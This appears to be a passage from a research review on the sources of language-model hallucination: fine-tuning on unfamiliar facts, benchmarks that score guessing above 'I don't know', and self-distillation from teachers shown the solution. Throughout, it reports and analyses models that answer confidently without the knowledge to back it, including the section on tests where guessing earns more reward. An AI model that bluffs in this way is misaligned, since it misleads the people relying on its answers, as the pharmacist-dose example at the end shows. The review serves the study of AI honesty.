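All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet one refused to write 214 biographies and another only four. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment suggests that the difference comes from the other training answers. When those answers contain only what the model had already learned, refusals coincide with gaps in its knowledge, but if they also contain claims it hadn't learned, answering and refusing no longer depend on its knowledge.

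The test has some weaknesses. Accuracy was almost the same with 50 and 0 per cent known claims, so it didn't rise steadily with the share of known claims. The training answers with more known claims were also longer, and the researchers tested only one model on one data set.

Because Becker and colleagues count every unsupported claim, including claims about people of whom the base model had little or no knowledge, their results bear on Gao's argument in a way that Kaplan and colleagues' do not. Some of the improvement could still come from reduced interference, since Kaplan and colleagues found a 7.4-point loss of known facts even after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. But a model that had only kept more of its knowledge should have stated more true facts. The model trained on rewritten answers stated fewer and refused much more often, as we would expect if Gao is right. Fine-tuning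 on unknown facts thus seems both to make a model forget some of its earlier knowledge and to train it to give answers that conceal the gaps in that knowledge.

The two repairs also differ. Self-distillation protects old facts, but the training answers still give the model examples of answering questions beyond its knowledge. When Becker and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to keep it within what it knows, the share of supported claims fell slightly, because the base model's answers already contained invented facts.

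*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps the training answers and adds a penalty when the model becomes very confident in a word that states a poorly supported fact. The penalty is proportional to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to that word, so it rises steeply as p approaches 1. The penalty improved factual accuracy, but the researchers had to keep it small to avoid weakening the model's general abilities.

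### Tests that reward guessing

Confident guesses also have sources other than better-informed writers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a base model will make up facts even if everything in its pretraining text is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

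This explanation overlaps with Gao's, because pretraining is also imitation. Someone who writes an obituary knows the person's date of birth, but a model that learns to produce obituaries has to give a date whether or not it knows the right one.

Gao expected reinforcement learning to help, because an overconfident agent will usually earn less reward. Whether it helps depends on how the reward treats "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests therefore favour models that guess.

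They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. For a model that is 90 per cent confident, the expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as from declining. At 30 per cent confidence, it is 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.

Kang and colleagues had already shown that rewards can change behaviour in this way. In training, they gave models 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On a question with four options, a blind guess averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when declining to answer also scored −3, but increasingly declined when it scored 0.

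Some newer tests do penalise guesses. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced one called AA-Omniscience. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer to a difficult question than a correct one. The test's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

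The late 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* differ widely. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. Since the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, it must have answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 per cent it didn't get right, so the most accurate model still often guessed when it lacked the answer.

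A much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, had a rate of only 8 per cent, which suggests that a model can know little and still avoid guessing. Artificial Analysis changed the set of questions in October 2026, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from the launch. They also don't measure how much of each model's guessing comes from its training answers and how much from its rewards.

### Teachers that have seen the solution

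In some recent training methods, the better-informed demonstrator is another copy of the same model. Developers show the teacher copy a worked solution and train the student copy, which sees only the problem, to match the teacher's output. Both this approach and Kaplan and colleagues' method are called self-distillation, but the teacher in Kaplan and colleagues' method had no extra information.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only some of the time. They counted occurrences of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

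| | Model sees only the problem | Model also sees the full solution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30% | 98% |
| Average length in tokens | 13,054 | 1,873 |
| Expressions of doubt per answer | 182.5 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, written either with or without the solution in view. Before this training, the model scored 54.8 per cent on AIME24, a set of competition problems. It scored 51.0 per cent after training on answers written without the solution, and 20.2 per cent after training on answers written with it. A teacher that has the solution can go straight to it, but a student that copies this style stops checking its work, which it still needs to do.

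To test whether the lost expressions of doubt mattered, the researchers penalised those ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's scores fell again, though by less. Its answers also became shorter, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of losing the words from the effect of losing the checking that usually follows them. Earlier researchers had found that a similar method made answers shorter and more accurate in chemistry, where the training and test questions covered the same six types of problem. The confident style does the most harm on problems unlike those the student has practised.

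The student's difficulty resembles the one Swamy and colleagues studied in robots. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws this comparison and proves that a student can at best match the teacher's behaviour averaged over the solutions the teacher might have seen. Where a small student had gone wrong, a teacher with the solution recovered the right answer in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for the student. The student can't copy whatever part of that advantage depends on having the solution.

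*PAST* (2026) proves that a student model can learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. Suppose the student has to write ten digits, each 0 or 1, and succeeds only if they are all the same. If it picks each digit at random, it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's attempt and writes that digit every time, so it always succeeds. At each point in the attempt, training moves the student towards the digit the teacher would write next. But the student's earlier digits give no clue to the last one, so given only those digits, the teacher is equally likely to write 0 or 1. The student already chooses between them with equal probability, so it learns nothing, even though it could always succeed by repeating its own first digit.

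Even the teacher's advantage can be small. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether a teacher that had seen the solution chose better ways to continue after a student's mistake than the student did. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the teacher's choices raised the success rate from 57.4 to 63.1 per cent. The rate rose by 0.7 percentage points with 4 billion parameters and fell by 1.2 points with 8 billion, but neither difference was reliable.

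The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) attributes the harm to the kind of information the teacher receives, not to self-distillation itself. Kim and colleagues' results support this. When they removed the detailed reasoning from the solution and left only a short write-up, the teacher's answers expressed doubt almost as often as they did without help, and training on its guidance did less damage. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) takes another approach, training the teacher and the student together as one network.

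### A failure of honesty

A language model can invent a film title without having a goal that the writers of its training answers lacked. A writer who knows her subject may follow the rule "say what you have good reason to believe". Her answers also fit the rule "always give a definite answer", because she always has one. The two rules differ only on questions she can't answer, and the training data contain few of those. Kang and colleagues got a model to admit ignorance instead of making up answers by changing how it learned to respond to unfamiliar questions. Their experiment gives no evidence that the model wanted to deceive anyone before the change.

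The result is still a failure of honesty, because the model answers as if it had knowledge it lacks. Not every false answer is a failure of honesty. A model that places Milan in Greece after learning about Bergadena has lost a fact, and it may have no sign that anything is wrong. Rewards for guessing come closer to instilling a bad aim, because they favour a model that bluffs even when it could tell that it doesn't know. But Kalai and colleagues only analyse which answers the scoring rewards, so their work doesn't show what a model trained on it is trying to do.

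A model could also learn a person's values correctly and still mislead people. Suppose a pharmacist who cares about patients' safety writes training answers about medicines, and gives exact doses because she knows them. A model trained on her answers endangers patients if it guesses doses and states them just as exactly, even if it would rank every outcome for those patients as she does. If she hadn't known a dose, her concern for safety would have made her look it up. To teach the model to do that, developers would need her to show what she does when she is unsure, and to attach those examples to the questions the model can't answer, which differ from the ones she can't answer.
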